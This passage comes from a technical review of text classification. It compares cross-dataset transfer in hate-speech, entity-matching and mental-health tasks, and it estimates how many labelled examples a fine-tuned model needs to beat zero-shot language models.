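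The difference in frequencies can't be the whole explanation. HASOC19 and OffensEval20 have similar proportions, and on both the tuned model stayed below its zero-shot score even when its training included data from the target dataset. A lopsided training set may itself be the problem, because it rewards a model for favouring the common answer, while macro-F1 weights both classes equally. If 85% of the test texts are targeted, a model that always answers "targeted" gets a macro-F1 of about 46, close to the score of 44.0 on HASOC19-C.

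The datasets also define "targeted" differently. Under HatEval19's guidelines, a tweet is targeted only if it attacks an individual, whereas HASOC19 also counts attacks on groups. A tweet that insults all immigrants would be untargeted in HatEval19 but targeted in HASOC19, so a model that had learned either dataset's rule perfectly would mislabel the tweet under the other's. The narrower definition probably also explains part of the difference in frequencies, because it counts attacks on groups as untargeted.

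Training on a dataset with similar definitions can help, but apparently only if the model has also seen the target dataset's labels. AMI18 and EDOS both sort abuse of women into categories, some of which overlap heavily. Training on all the datasets instead of AMI18 alone raised the score on AMI18's categories from 64.3 to 73.4. With AMI18 left out, the model scored 42.1, almost the same as the untuned model's 41.6. That score also includes a task with no equivalent in the other datasets, so it may understate how much the related categories in EDOS helped.

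### Entity matching

Entity matching is a useful comparison because it leaves less room for disagreement over labels than deciding what counts as hate. The task is to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as one pair of headphones listed by two shops. People may still disagree about whether different versions or bundles match.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2024) trained models on one dataset at a time, using between 2,500 and about 23,000 labelled pairs. The table gives F1 on the matching pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that Meta had already instruction-tuned. The datasets in the last two columns contain scientific papers, and the others contain products.

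| Trained on | Abt-Buy | Amazon-Google | Walmart-Amazon | WDC Products | DBLP-ACM | DBLP-Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6 | 49.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 85.5 | 67.7 |
| Abt-Buy | 87.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 66.1 | 79.6 | 42.9 |
| Amazon-Google | 67.5 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| Walmart-Amazon | 86.2 | 60.4 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 51.2 |
| WDC Products | 81.8 | 52.3 | 53.7 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
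| DBLP-ACM | 58.0 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 97.4 | 79.6 |
| DBLP-Scholar | 65.7 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 | 96.7 | 93.0 |

To summarise such results, Steiner and colleagues divide the gain from training on another dataset by the gain from training on the target:

```
transfer gain = (F1 trained on source − F1 zero-shot)
                / (F1 trained on target − F1 zero-shot)
```

Training on Abt-Buy raised the Abt-Buy score by 30.8 points, and training on WDC Products raised it by 25.2, or 82% as much. This percentage, the transfer gain, was 59% across all pairs of product datasets. It is the same measure as the surviving share of HIPPO's gain, and the 59% is close to the 54% for hate-speech tasks that have an equivalent in other datasets.

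OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from the same year, kept much less. Steiner and colleagues report its transfer gain between product datasets as 15%, but the scores in their table give about 20%. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 73 on the four product datasets, compared with 50 for Llama. On Abt-Buy, Llama fine-tuned on other product data reached at most 86, while GPT-4o mini scored 88 without fine-tuning. Much of Llama's transfer therefore seems to come from improving a general ability that the stronger GPT-4o mini already had.

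Training on products made Llama worse at matching papers in all eight combinations, by 11 points on average. A match means nearly the same thing for products and papers, so a difference in definition is an unlikely cause. The model may have learned cues that work only for products. The records also differed in form, since those for products contained only a title, while those for papers also listed authors, venue and year.

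Changes to the training data can help one kind of transfer and harm another. Adding one version of structured explanations of why two products matched raised the transfer gain from 72% to 83% when models were trained on WDC Products and tested on the other product datasets, but it lowered the score on DBLP-ACM from 74.5 to 55.6.

Zhang, Groth and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into Cross-Dataset Entity Matching*, used the leave-one-dataset-out design with 11 datasets, which also covered restaurants, beer, music and films. Their best tuned model, a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 87.5 on the datasets left out of its training, compared with 87.4 for zero-shot GPT-4. But GPT-4 led by almost 20 points on WDC Products, while the small model led by 19 on music and 13 on beer. The study has no score for the small model before tuning, so we can't tell how much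 of its performance came from training on the other datasets.

The same study found no significant benefit from training on another dataset in the target's domain. The two studies define domains differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the gains between product datasets. Steiner and colleagues treat all four shopping datasets as one domain. Zhang and colleagues count software and electronics as separate domains, so a model tested on the electronics in Walmart-Amazon had still trained on similar goods from Abt-Buy. Zhang and colleagues also compared scores on different targets instead of adding or removing related data for the same target, so their result is weak evidence against a benefit.

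In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, much the same team (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later trained a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, on each of nine datasets and tested it on the other eight. They measured transfer by retention, the F1 after training on the source dataset as a percentage of the F1 after training on the target. When the model generated "yes" or "no", its F1 on the other datasets averaged 73.8, with a mean retention of 83.6%. When it used a newly added classification layer instead, the average F1 was only 64.9. They suggest that generating the answer lets the model adapt an existing ability, whereas a new layer has to learn the decision from the source dataset alone.

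Retention looks more favourable than transfer gain because it doesn't subtract the model's zero-shot score. In the Steiner study, GPT-4o mini scored 83.5 on Abt-Buy after training on Amazon-Google, which is 89% of the 94.1 it reached with Abt-Buy's own data. But it had scored 87.7 without any training, so its transfer gain was −65%. A model can therefore have a retention of 83.6% even if training lowered its score. On the nine datasets in the 2026 study, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 82.0 zero-shot, 8 points above the average for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on a different dataset.

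### Mental-health texts

In mental-health classification, the largest reported gains are on datasets that were part of the training. *Mental-LLM* (2023) describes versions of Alpaca and FLAN-T5 tuned on six tasks from four datasets at once. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, rose by 23 points for Alpaca and 15 for FLAN-T5. Like HIPPO's scores with the target dataset included, these figures don't measure transfer.

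Two of the datasets, SDCNL and CSSRS-Suicide, concern suicide. *Beyond Scale* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes SDCNL as single posts of about 100 tokens, roughly half of them positive. CSSRS-Suicide has a label for each user instead of each post, with about 1,750 tokens per user and 79% positive labels in its training set. A model trained on SDCNL and tested on CSSRS-Suicide would have to classify users instead of posts, from longer texts and with a different mix of labels.

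Two datasets of the same task can also differ in difficulty for a model trained on neither. In zero-shot tests by Jia and colleagues, all five small models scored about 10 points lower on CSSRS-Suicide than on SDCNL. If a model trained on SDCNL showed the same difference, the drop alone wouldn't be evidence of memorisation.

Even the order of difficulty is uncertain. In *Mental-LLM*, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 on CSSRS-Suicide and 0.64 on SDCNL. Jia and colleagues cite that study as their source but report the opposite order, with a macro-F1 of 0.70 on CSSRS-Suicide and 0.80 on SDCNL. The different metrics can't explain the reversal, because macro-F1 can't be much higher than balanced accuracy when the labels are almost evenly split, as they are in SDCNL. CSSRS-Suicide also has only 100 test users, so differences of a few points there mean little.

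### Telling memorisation from a change of definition

Suppose that a model trained on dataset A agrees with only 62% of the labels in dataset B. It may have memorised features of A's texts, such as particular slurs or product names, and so fail to apply A's definition to new texts. Or it may apply A's definition well, while B's annotators used a different one. For yes-or-no labels, let a be the share of B's texts on which the model applies A's definition correctly, and m the share on which the two definitions give the same label. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the differences in definition, then

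```
agreement with B's labels = a·m + (1 − a)·(1 − m)
```

The last term covers texts on which the model misapplies A's definition but happens to give the answer that B's definition requires. Very different values of a and m can produce the same score.

| Main cause of the low score | a | m | Agreement with B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised A's texts | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| The definitions differ | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

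Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking annotators to relabel a few hundred of B's texts under A's guidelines. Comparing the new labels with the model's answers would give a, and comparing them with B's original labels would give m. The annotators would also need to relabel some of A's texts, because people disagree even when they follow the same guidelines, which would otherwise look like a difference in definition. None of the hate-speech or entity-matching studies included such a test.

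Texts that appear in two datasets offer an easier check, since they already have both sets of labels. While removing duplicates, Edman and colleagues found conflicting labels across datasets for only 75 examples. But they had first reduced the labels to two classes, which hides disagreements about targets or categories. They also don't report how many texts the datasets share, so the rate of conflict can't be calculated.

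A low value of a doesn't show what the model learned instead of the task. Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a dataset of film records. In the training data, only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs had identical titles, so a shared title was almost proof of a match. In the test data, 28.7% did. The smallest model with a classification layer had an F1 of 97.6, but the 8-billion-parameter version averaged only 85.0. The larger model found nearly all the true matches, but about a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong. When they redivided the data so that about 6% of non-matching pairs had identical titles in every part, F1 rose to about 98 at all three sizes. The definition of a match stayed the same, so it can't explain the original drop.

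Redividing the data also made the test easier, because far fewer of its pairs had misleading titles. Some of the improvement may come from that, although the smallest model scored 97.6 on the original test, so that test was manageable. A cleaner experiment would leave the test set unchanged and add non-matching pairs with identical titles only to the training data. If the score recovered, the model must have been relying on the titles.

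Relabelling is harder to arrange because it requires the original guidelines. Edman and colleagues left definitions out of their prompts because many of the 36 datasets had none available. For those datasets, researchers can only infer the definitions from the labels.

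## How many labelled examples it takes to beat a zero-shot model

Fine-tuning on labels from the target dataset teaches a model the annotators' definitions, even when the annotation guidelines have been lost. Labels cost money, so it matters how many a fine-tuned model needs to overtake a zero-shot one. Published estimates start at 30, and on one dataset a full training set of 14,939 labels was not clearly enough. Much of this variation comes from differences between tasks, but the estimates also depend on the zero-shot model used for comparison and on what counts as overtaking it.

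### Average and strict break-even points

Two models fine-tuned on the same number of labels can differ by many points, because they trained on different examples or started from different random weights. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, therefore define two break-even points. Write F(n) for the macro-F1 of a model fine-tuned on n labels, and Z for that of its rival:

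```
average break-even:  smallest n with  mean F(n) > mean Z
strict break-even:   smallest n with  mean F(n) − sd F(n) > mean Z + sd Z
```

Suppose a zero-shot model averages 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model trained on 100 labelled examples averages 82 with a standard deviation of 4. The trained model has passed the average break-even point but not the strict one, since 82 − 4 is less than 80 + 1. If training on 200 examples brings it to 85 with a standard deviation of 2, it has passed both.

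The strict break-even point matters to anyone who will train only one model. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a single fine-tuned model has an even chance of beating a single run of its rival at the average break-even point, and an 84% to 92% chance at the strict one, depending on how much of the variation comes from each model.

### Eight datasets and eight models

Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight English classification datasets. Both are small encoders, models that can label text but not write it, with little more than 100 million parameters each. They were compared with six general models released between 2022 and 2024, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the others 20 times, but ran GPT-4o mini only 10 times because of its cost. Every repeat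 used a new split of the data and a new sample of labels.

The table compares the best fine-tuned encoder with the best model of every other kind. Each cell gives the average break-even point, followed by the strict one.

| Dataset | Classes | Against zero-shot prompting | Against few-shot prompting | Against a general model tuned on the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 | 20,000 / never |
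| MRPC (paraphrase) | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 | 750 / 1,750 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never | 1,800 / never |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never | 5,000 / 7,500 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 | 2,500 / never |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 | 200 / 900 |
| SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never | 40 / never |
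| DB Pedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 500 |

On AG News, an encoder needs 40 labels, or about ten for each of the four topics, to beat zero-shot prompting on average, and 60 to beat it reliably despite variation between runs. On BoolQ, it needs 4,250 labels to win on average and 6,000 to win reliably. The proportion of extra labels needed for reliability is similar (50% on AG News and 41% on BoolQ), but on BoolQ it means annotating another 1,750 pairs of passages and questions.

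The break-even point of 100 labelled samples in the paper's subtitle is a rough average over many comparisons, and it describes none of these datasets well. The eight zero-shot break-even points in the table have a median of 195 and a mean of 680. Four are at 40 or below, and the others are at 350 or above.

Few-shot prompting is harder to beat than zero-shot prompting, especially on SST2, where the average break-even point rises from 350 labels to 9,000. Its scores are also erratic because they depend on which examples go into the prompt. On SNIPS, the encoder overtakes few-shot prompting on average at 50 labels, but doesn't reach the strict break-even point even with all of the roughly 15,000 labels in the dataset.

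The strict figures don't account for differences in prompt format. Pecher and colleagues wrote a single format, tuned it on Mistral-7B and used it for every general model. Wording can matter a lot, as it did for FLAN, so a better prompt for each model might have raised some of these break-even points considerably.

### Why some tasks need more labels

All four binary datasets in the table need at least 350 labels, while none of the others needs more than 40. Two classes should be easier to learn than 14, so the number of classes probably isn't the reason. The binary datasets all come from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks and mostly test whether a model understands a sentence or the relation between two texts. The other four involve classifying text by topic, intent or question type. Eight datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

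The kind of task is a more plausible explanation. A few words often reveal the topic of a news story, and ten examples per topic may be enough for an encoder to learn those words. In BoolQ, no particular word signals "yes", so the model has to compare the question with the passage. A large model has largely learned to do this in pretraining, while a small one must learn it from the labels. Even with the full training set, BERT didn't beat most of the models it was compared with on BoolQ.

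The break-even point depends just as much on the zero-shot model's score. The labels "positive" and "negative" need little explanation, but TREC's "entity" and "description" don't make clear where one type of question ends and the other begins. On SNIPS, Flan-T5 scored only 42.5% without examples, so an encoder had a low score to beat. Pecher and colleagues could not rule out that some of the general models had been trained on some of these datasets, which would raise the break-even point.

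### The "instruction-tuned" models had seen the target's labels

Pecher and colleagues call the models in the table's last column "instruction-tuned", but they use the term differently from most of the work on FLAN and its successors. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on labelled examples from the target dataset, written as instructions, so the results don't measure performance on unseen datasets.

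With only 10 labelled examples, these models came close to their scores with the full training set. They could already do most of the tasks and needed to learn only the labels and the format. They also got solved examples in their prompts at test time, and Pecher and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences in score between sample sizes to those examples rather than to the training.

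The column is still useful because it compares two ways of using the same labels. An encoder needs 20,000 labels on SST2 to catch up with a general model trained on the same data, but only 40 on SNIPS. Someone who can run a model with 7 billion parameters will often get more from a small set of labels by training that model instead of an encoder.

### Typed decision models

The zero-shot models in that comparison are now at least two years old. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures break-even points against Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev is a typed decision model, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It doesn't write anything, so it can't lose points for an invalid answer.

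They trained three kinds of competing model, using anywhere from 100 labelled examples to the full training set. The first was DeBERTa-v3-large, a bigger and newer encoder than those in the 2024 study. The second was Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, with a QLoRA adapter (LoRA trained on a compressed copy of the model). The third and simplest was a logistic regression on word counts.

They define break-even differently again, as the smallest tested number of labels at which the 95% interval for the fine-tuned model's average macro-F1 advantage over Jev is entirely above zero. The interval accounts for variation across training runs and in the choice of test examples. This shows that the fine-tuned model is better on average, not that any one run is likely to beat Jev. The table gives the range between that number of labels and the next smaller one tested.

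| Dataset | Classes | Jev, macro-F1 | DeBERTa overtakes Jev | Qwen3.5-4B with adapter overtakes Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial news sentiment) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
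| CLINC150 (requests to a virtual assistant) | 150 | 97.8 | Not clearly, even with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

On hate speech, DeBERTa led Jev by 2.3 points with 100 labels, though the interval included zero, and by 8.9 points with 250. On CLINC150, DeBERTa trailed by 76 points with 100 labels, which left a third of the classes with no examples. With the full training set, it led by 0.4 points, but the interval included zero. The word-count model overtook Jev only on hate speech, where it needed between 500 and 1,000 labels.

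Here the break-even point rises with the number of classes, the opposite of the pattern in the 2024 study. Iqbal and colleagues give two reasons, which their data can't separate. More classes means fewer labels for each, so 2,500 labels are about 833 per class on HateXplain but 17 on CLINC150. Jev also leaves much less room for improvement on the assistant requests than on hate speech. The second reason fits both studies, since a zero-shot model is easy to overtake where it scores badly, whether the dataset has three classes or seven.

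The adapter needed far fewer labels than DeBERTa on the datasets with many classes. With 100 labels, it was 2.6 points behind Jev on CLINC150 and 2.9 behind on HWU64. Qwen3.5-4B can use the options' names and descriptions before any training, so it doesn't have to learn each class from labelled examples alone.

### Restricted options on the assistant datasets

The results for CLINC150 and HWU64 come from an easier task than choosing among all the labels in each dataset. Iqbal and colleagues divided the 150 labels of CLINC150 into eight fixed groups, and each test question listed only the 18 or 19 labels in the group that contained the right answer. On HWU64, each question listed 21 or 22 of the 64 labels. The researchers had first tried options chosen for their similarity to the right answer, but found that a classifier could usually identify the answer from the list of options alone.

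Every system was given the same options, so the comparison between them is fair, but a real assistant would first have to find the right group. When Iqbal and colleagues used a simple classifier for that step, it chose the wrong group for 6.2% of CLINC150 requests and 7.0% of HWU64 requests, and every system's accuracy fell by five or six points.

The restriction may also favour the zero-shot model. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev on a version of CLINC150 where it had to choose among 76 answers at once, including one for requests outside the known intents. Jev scored 86.0, almost 10 points below the published fine-tuned model. The two tests differ in more than the number of options, but the second result suggests that 14,939 labels would be enough to beat Jev on the full task.

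### Labels that the counts leave out

A model described as "trained on 100 labels" may have used many more. In their main experiment, Iqbal and colleagues chose the learning rate and the best checkpoint using a separate development set of 2,994 labelled examples for CLINC150 and 775 for the financial news. Someone with only 100 labels could not tune a model this way.

They therefore repeated the experiment under a more realistic rule, with a fifth of each label budget held back for such choices. DeBERTa did much worse with very few labels, falling from 64.3 to 51.0 on financial news with a budget of 100. Its break-even ranges stayed the same, because at the point where it overtook Jev it had enough labels for both training and these choices. The adapter on Qwen3.5-4B had led Jev by 0.4 points on CLINC150 with 2,500 labels, but now trailed by 0.2, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.3. So 2,500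 labels are still enough to beat Jev on four datasets, and on CLINC150 the two models are level.

The training schedule also affected the results, and it is easy to mistake the effect of poor training for a shortage of labels. In the main experiment, DeBERTa scored 51.5 on CLINC150 with 1,000 labels, less than it had scored with 500. In the repeat, which used longer training, it scored 77.4, even though only 800 of the 1,000 labels were available for training.

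Labels can improve the zero-shot side too, without any change to the model's weights. Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels and a validation set to rewrite Jev's questions automatically and to combine the answers with a small logistic regression. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between Jev's original score and the published fine-tuned model this closed:

```
share of gap closed = (new score − Jev's zero-shot score)
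                      / (published method − Jev's zero-shot score)
```

The median share over 13 tests was 72%, compared with 59% for encoders fine-tuned on the same labels and 97% for a LoRA adapter on Qwen3.8-27B. A positive share means that a method beat zero-shot Jev, so the encoders needed fewer than 500 training labels to do so on at least half of these tests. But using those 500 labels on the questions would have worked slightly better. Comparing a fine-tuned encoder only with a model that uses no labels therefore makes fine-tuning the encoder look like a better use of labels than it is.

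### Whether the break-even point is moving

TREC appears in both break-even studies. In 2024, an encoder needed 30 labels to overtake the best zero-shot model on average. In 2026, a stronger encoder needed about 765 labels, about 25 times as many, to overtake Jev on average. The 765 figure is a rough interpolation between the label counts tested.

The better zero-shot model is only part of the explanation. Iqbal and colleagues gave Jev a sentence describing each type of question, while Pecher and colleagues' prompt contained only six one-word labels. One label, "Expression", apparently covered questions about abbreviations, which few people would guess. Both studies also used public data, which has had more time to end up in the newer models' training data.

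*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests several generations of zero-shot models with the same prompts against the same fine-tuned encoders. The 14 test sets, most of which are not public, cover sentiment, topic and genre in English and five South Slavic languages. The table shows average ranks among ten systems, where 1 is best.

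| System | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | 8.79 |

On parliamentary sentiment, zero-shot GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below an encoder fine-tuned on 13,000 labelled sentences, but stronger models matched or beat the encoder. With those models available, having 13,000 labels no longer clearly justified fine-tuning. The improvement came between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, with almost no further gain from GPT-5. On genre and topic, where the classes depend on written guidelines, fine-tuned encoders still beat most of the zero-shot models.

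*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best zero-shot systems came within about one point of encoders trained on the full target dataset. The task was to sort social-media posts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. Ten datasets were too few to rule out a true gap of four or five points, and on individual datasets either approach won by as much as 22 points. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest dataset.

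These tasks have familiar labels. Šuppa and Kopčan looked at a wider range by taking 24 papers from language-technology conferences and replacing each paper's predictor with zero-shot Jev. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but most of those 12 methods had not trained on the task's human labels. Among the 38 methods that had trained on the paper's labelled data, Jev matched only four. The researchers deliberately picked many hard cases, so these proportions don't describe classification tasks in general.

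They attribute over half of the 34 shortfalls to annotation conventions that the label names don't reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. The label applies to 150 test posts, but Jev assigned it to only 85. Adding sentences that described such conventions raised Jev's calibrated scores by just 2.5 points on average, so either the conventions don't fully explain the shortfalls or a sentence is a poor substitute for examples.

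Other recent comparisons also favour fine-tuning when the categories are specialised. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, the best zero-shot model it tested on classifying terrorist attacks, was 65.9% accurate, compared with 72.9% for the weakest fine-tuned model. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) sorted German survey answers about reasons for taking part into 22 categories, and only a fine-tuned GPT-4o did well enough to be useful.

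The number of labelled examples needed can vary by a factor of ten even within one task. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tests a model made to find personal data in text. A fine-tuned encoder overtook that model with 100 labelled examples in French, German and Spanish, about 500 in synthetic English text and about 1,000 in synthetic medical text. On the medical text, the encoder's final lead was just over one point.

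For small encoders, the number of labels needed to beat a zero-shot model has probably risen sharply on tasks whose labels mean what they seem to mean, but it has changed much less where annotators followed their own rules. The models available for fine-tuning have also improved. An adapter on a model with 4 billion parameters overtook Jev with 100 labels or fewer on two of five datasets, so a small number of labels can still be enough when they are used to train a current language model. Iqbal and colleagues did not test the strongest general models of 2026, which might be harder to beat than Jev.

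### The same model on a second dataset

A break-even point applies only to the dataset that supplied the labels. If a fine-tuned model has learned shortcuts from its few examples, it may not beat the zero-shot model on other data. Some early studies found that fine-tuned models generalised worse than prompted ones, but these studies compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. In one study, the prompted model, GPT-3, had 500 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned model.

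Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this difference in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used Meta's OPT models in seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all untuned and pretrained on the same text. They gave each model 16 labelled entailment examples, either in its prompt or as training data, and repeated this with ten different samples. The examples came from RTE or from MNLI without its neutral pairs.

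The second dataset was HANS, which tests whether models infer entailment from shared words. For example, "The nurse was called by the lawyer" contains every word of "The nurse called the lawyer" but doesn't entail it. HANS uses the same notion of entailment as the training data, so a low score suggests that the model relied on shared words, not that the definition changed. The table shows how many accuracy points higher fine-tuning scored than few-shot prompting on HANS, for models of the same size.

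| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | 0 |
| 350M | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3B | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7B | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| 13B | +11 | +8 |
| 30B | −2 | 0 |

Few-shot fine-tuning was at least as good as few-shot prompting at nearly every model size, so the earlier results probably reflected the difference in model size. Mosbach and colleagues found much the same with the Pythia models, where fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 points at 12 billion. The larger OPT models improved further on HANS with up to 128 training examples, while the smallest performed poorly however many examples they had.

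Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting for the 30-billion-parameter model, but the table doesn't support this. The table uses the checkpoint that scored best on the original dataset. Their more favourable results use the checkpoint that scored best on HANS, the second dataset, and finding it requires HANS labels. They found that 50 labels were enough to identify a good checkpoint. The choice mattered most for the smaller models, which did well on HANS only with checkpoints selected by HANS score.

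The experiment has other limits. It compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting of base models, not with a zero-shot instruction-tuned model, which would probably be harder to beat. On a paraphrase dataset, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer, so there was hardly any ability to transfer.

Later controlled tests disagree about whether in-context learning or fine-tuning generalises better. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models new facts, either in the prompt or through training, and found that they drew conclusions more flexibly from facts in the prompt. Adding such conclusions to the training data improved the fine-tuned models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages to keep pretraining knowledge out of the test. It found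 that fine-tuning was better on strings like those in the training data, and that the two methods were equal on different strings. The three results could all be right, because learning a fact, learning a grammar and learning a classification rule are different tasks.

All of these experiments keep the same annotators, whereas moving to another real dataset usually changes them. Piccolo and colleagues tested such a move by training encoders on the whole training split of one emotion dataset and testing them on the others. The best zero-shot systems beat these encoders by 8 to 15 points, but trailed encoders trained on the target dataset by about a point. For one of the two encoders, Piccolo and colleagues could not show that the advantage would extend to other datasets. HIPPO likewise lost most of its gain on hate speech when it was trained without the target dataset. A fine-tuned encoder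 may therefore fail to reach the break-even point on a second dataset with its own annotators, even with thousands of labels from the first.

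## Whether instruction tuning makes later few-shot fine-tuning easier

Few-shot fine-tuning can start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. An instruction-tuned model already answers in a usable form, so the few labeled examples could be used to teach it the annotators' definitions. But instruction tuning may also have overwritten knowledge from pretraining that the new task needs. *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?*, a guide to Unsloth's fine-tuning software, recommends instruction-tuned models, partly because they need less data, but the experimental evidence is more divided.

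### Learned prompts for FLAN

Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, using prompt tuning. This method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, which act like words in a prompt but needn't correspond to real ones. For each of eight datasets from the SuperGLUE benchmark, they trained ten vectors on each model. In each case, FLAN's instruction tuning had excluded every dataset in the same task cluster as the one being tested.

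With 32 labelled examples, FLAN averaged 78.1 over the eight datasets and LaMDA-PT averaged 63.8. FLAN led by more than 10 points on four of them. With the full training sets, its average lead was 8 points. The table compares each model's 32-example scores on five datasets with its zero-shot scores using written prompts. Scores are accuracy, except for MultiRC, which uses F1.

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, 32 examples | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, 32 examples |
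|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.0 | 55.5 | 80.2 | 77.5 |
| RTE | 73.3 | 52.4 | 78.3 | 83.0 |
| CB | 42.9 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 87.5 |
| MultiRC | 60.0 | 65.4 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| CoPA | 90.0 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 |

On BoolQ and RTE, the base model, LaMDA-PT, did far worse with a learned prompt than with a written prompt and no examples. Its learned-prompt scores were close to the 50 that guessing would give. Much of FLAN's lead therefore comes from LaMDA-PT failing to pick up the task from ten vectors and 32 examples, even though it could already do the task fairly well with a written prompt. This happened even though Wei and colleagues had adjusted the training settings to suit LaMDA-PT. The result shows that a few trained vectors can steer FLAN more easily than LaMDA-PT, but it is weaker evidence that FLAN would learn faster if training changed its weights.

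### T-Few

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0 on 20 to 70 labelled examples from each of nine datasets that the T0 project had withheld. Their recipe, T-Few, keeps T0's weights fixed and trains vectors that rescale the numbers passing through each layer. If h is a list of those numbers and l is the learned vector, the model computes

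```
h′ = l ⊙ h          e.g. (1, 0.5, 1.5) ⊙ (2, −1, 4) = (2, −0.5, 6)
```

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every entry of l starts at 1, so training begins from an unchanged T0. The method, called (IA)³, was the only one of those they tried on the 3-billion-parameter T0 that beat training all the weights. Prompt tuning did poorly, and its accuracy sometimes swung wildly during training, which is another reason not to generalise from FLAN's learned prompts to fine-tuning as a whole.

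T-Few also adds two terms to the usual loss, both designed for choosing among listed answers. One penalises the model for giving probability to the words of wrong answers. The other compares the answers by their average log-probability per token, so that a long correct answer doesn't lose to a short wrong one:

```
β(y) = (1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y)
loss = −log [ exp β(correct answer) / Σ exp β(each listed answer) ]
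```

The table shows the median accuracy across the nine datasets and the computation needed for one prediction.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| T0, 11B, fine-tuned with T-Few | 72.4 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| T0, 11B, zero-shot | 66.9 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3, 175B, few-shot prompt | 66.6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| T0's base model, 11B, few-shot prompt | 49.6 | 4.5 × 10¹³ |

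Fine-tuning with T-Few on one dataset took about half an hour on a single GPU and cost about $2 at the time. It used only as much computation as 20 GPT-3 predictions with solved examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues then applied the same settings to RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks with 50 labels each and hidden test answers. T-Few scored 75.8, compared with 73.5 for a human baseline and 62.7 for GPT-3.

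These results show that few-shot fine-tuning improves an instruction-tuned model. The comparison includes no fine-tuned base model, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning improves later few-shot fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues chose T0 because it did best in preliminary experiments with several pretrained models, but the main paper gives no scores for the others.

They trained the new vectors on T0's own collection of tasks before fine-tuning on a target, and one of their smaller experiments tested more directly whether this step helped. On the 11-billion-parameter model, leaving out the step lowered the score by 1.6 points. Leaving out the two extra loss terms lowered it by 4.1 points, but leaving out both the terms and the step lowered it by only 2.5. Training on T0's tasks therefore helped when the loss included the extra terms, but seems to have lowered the final score by about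 1.6 points when it didn't.

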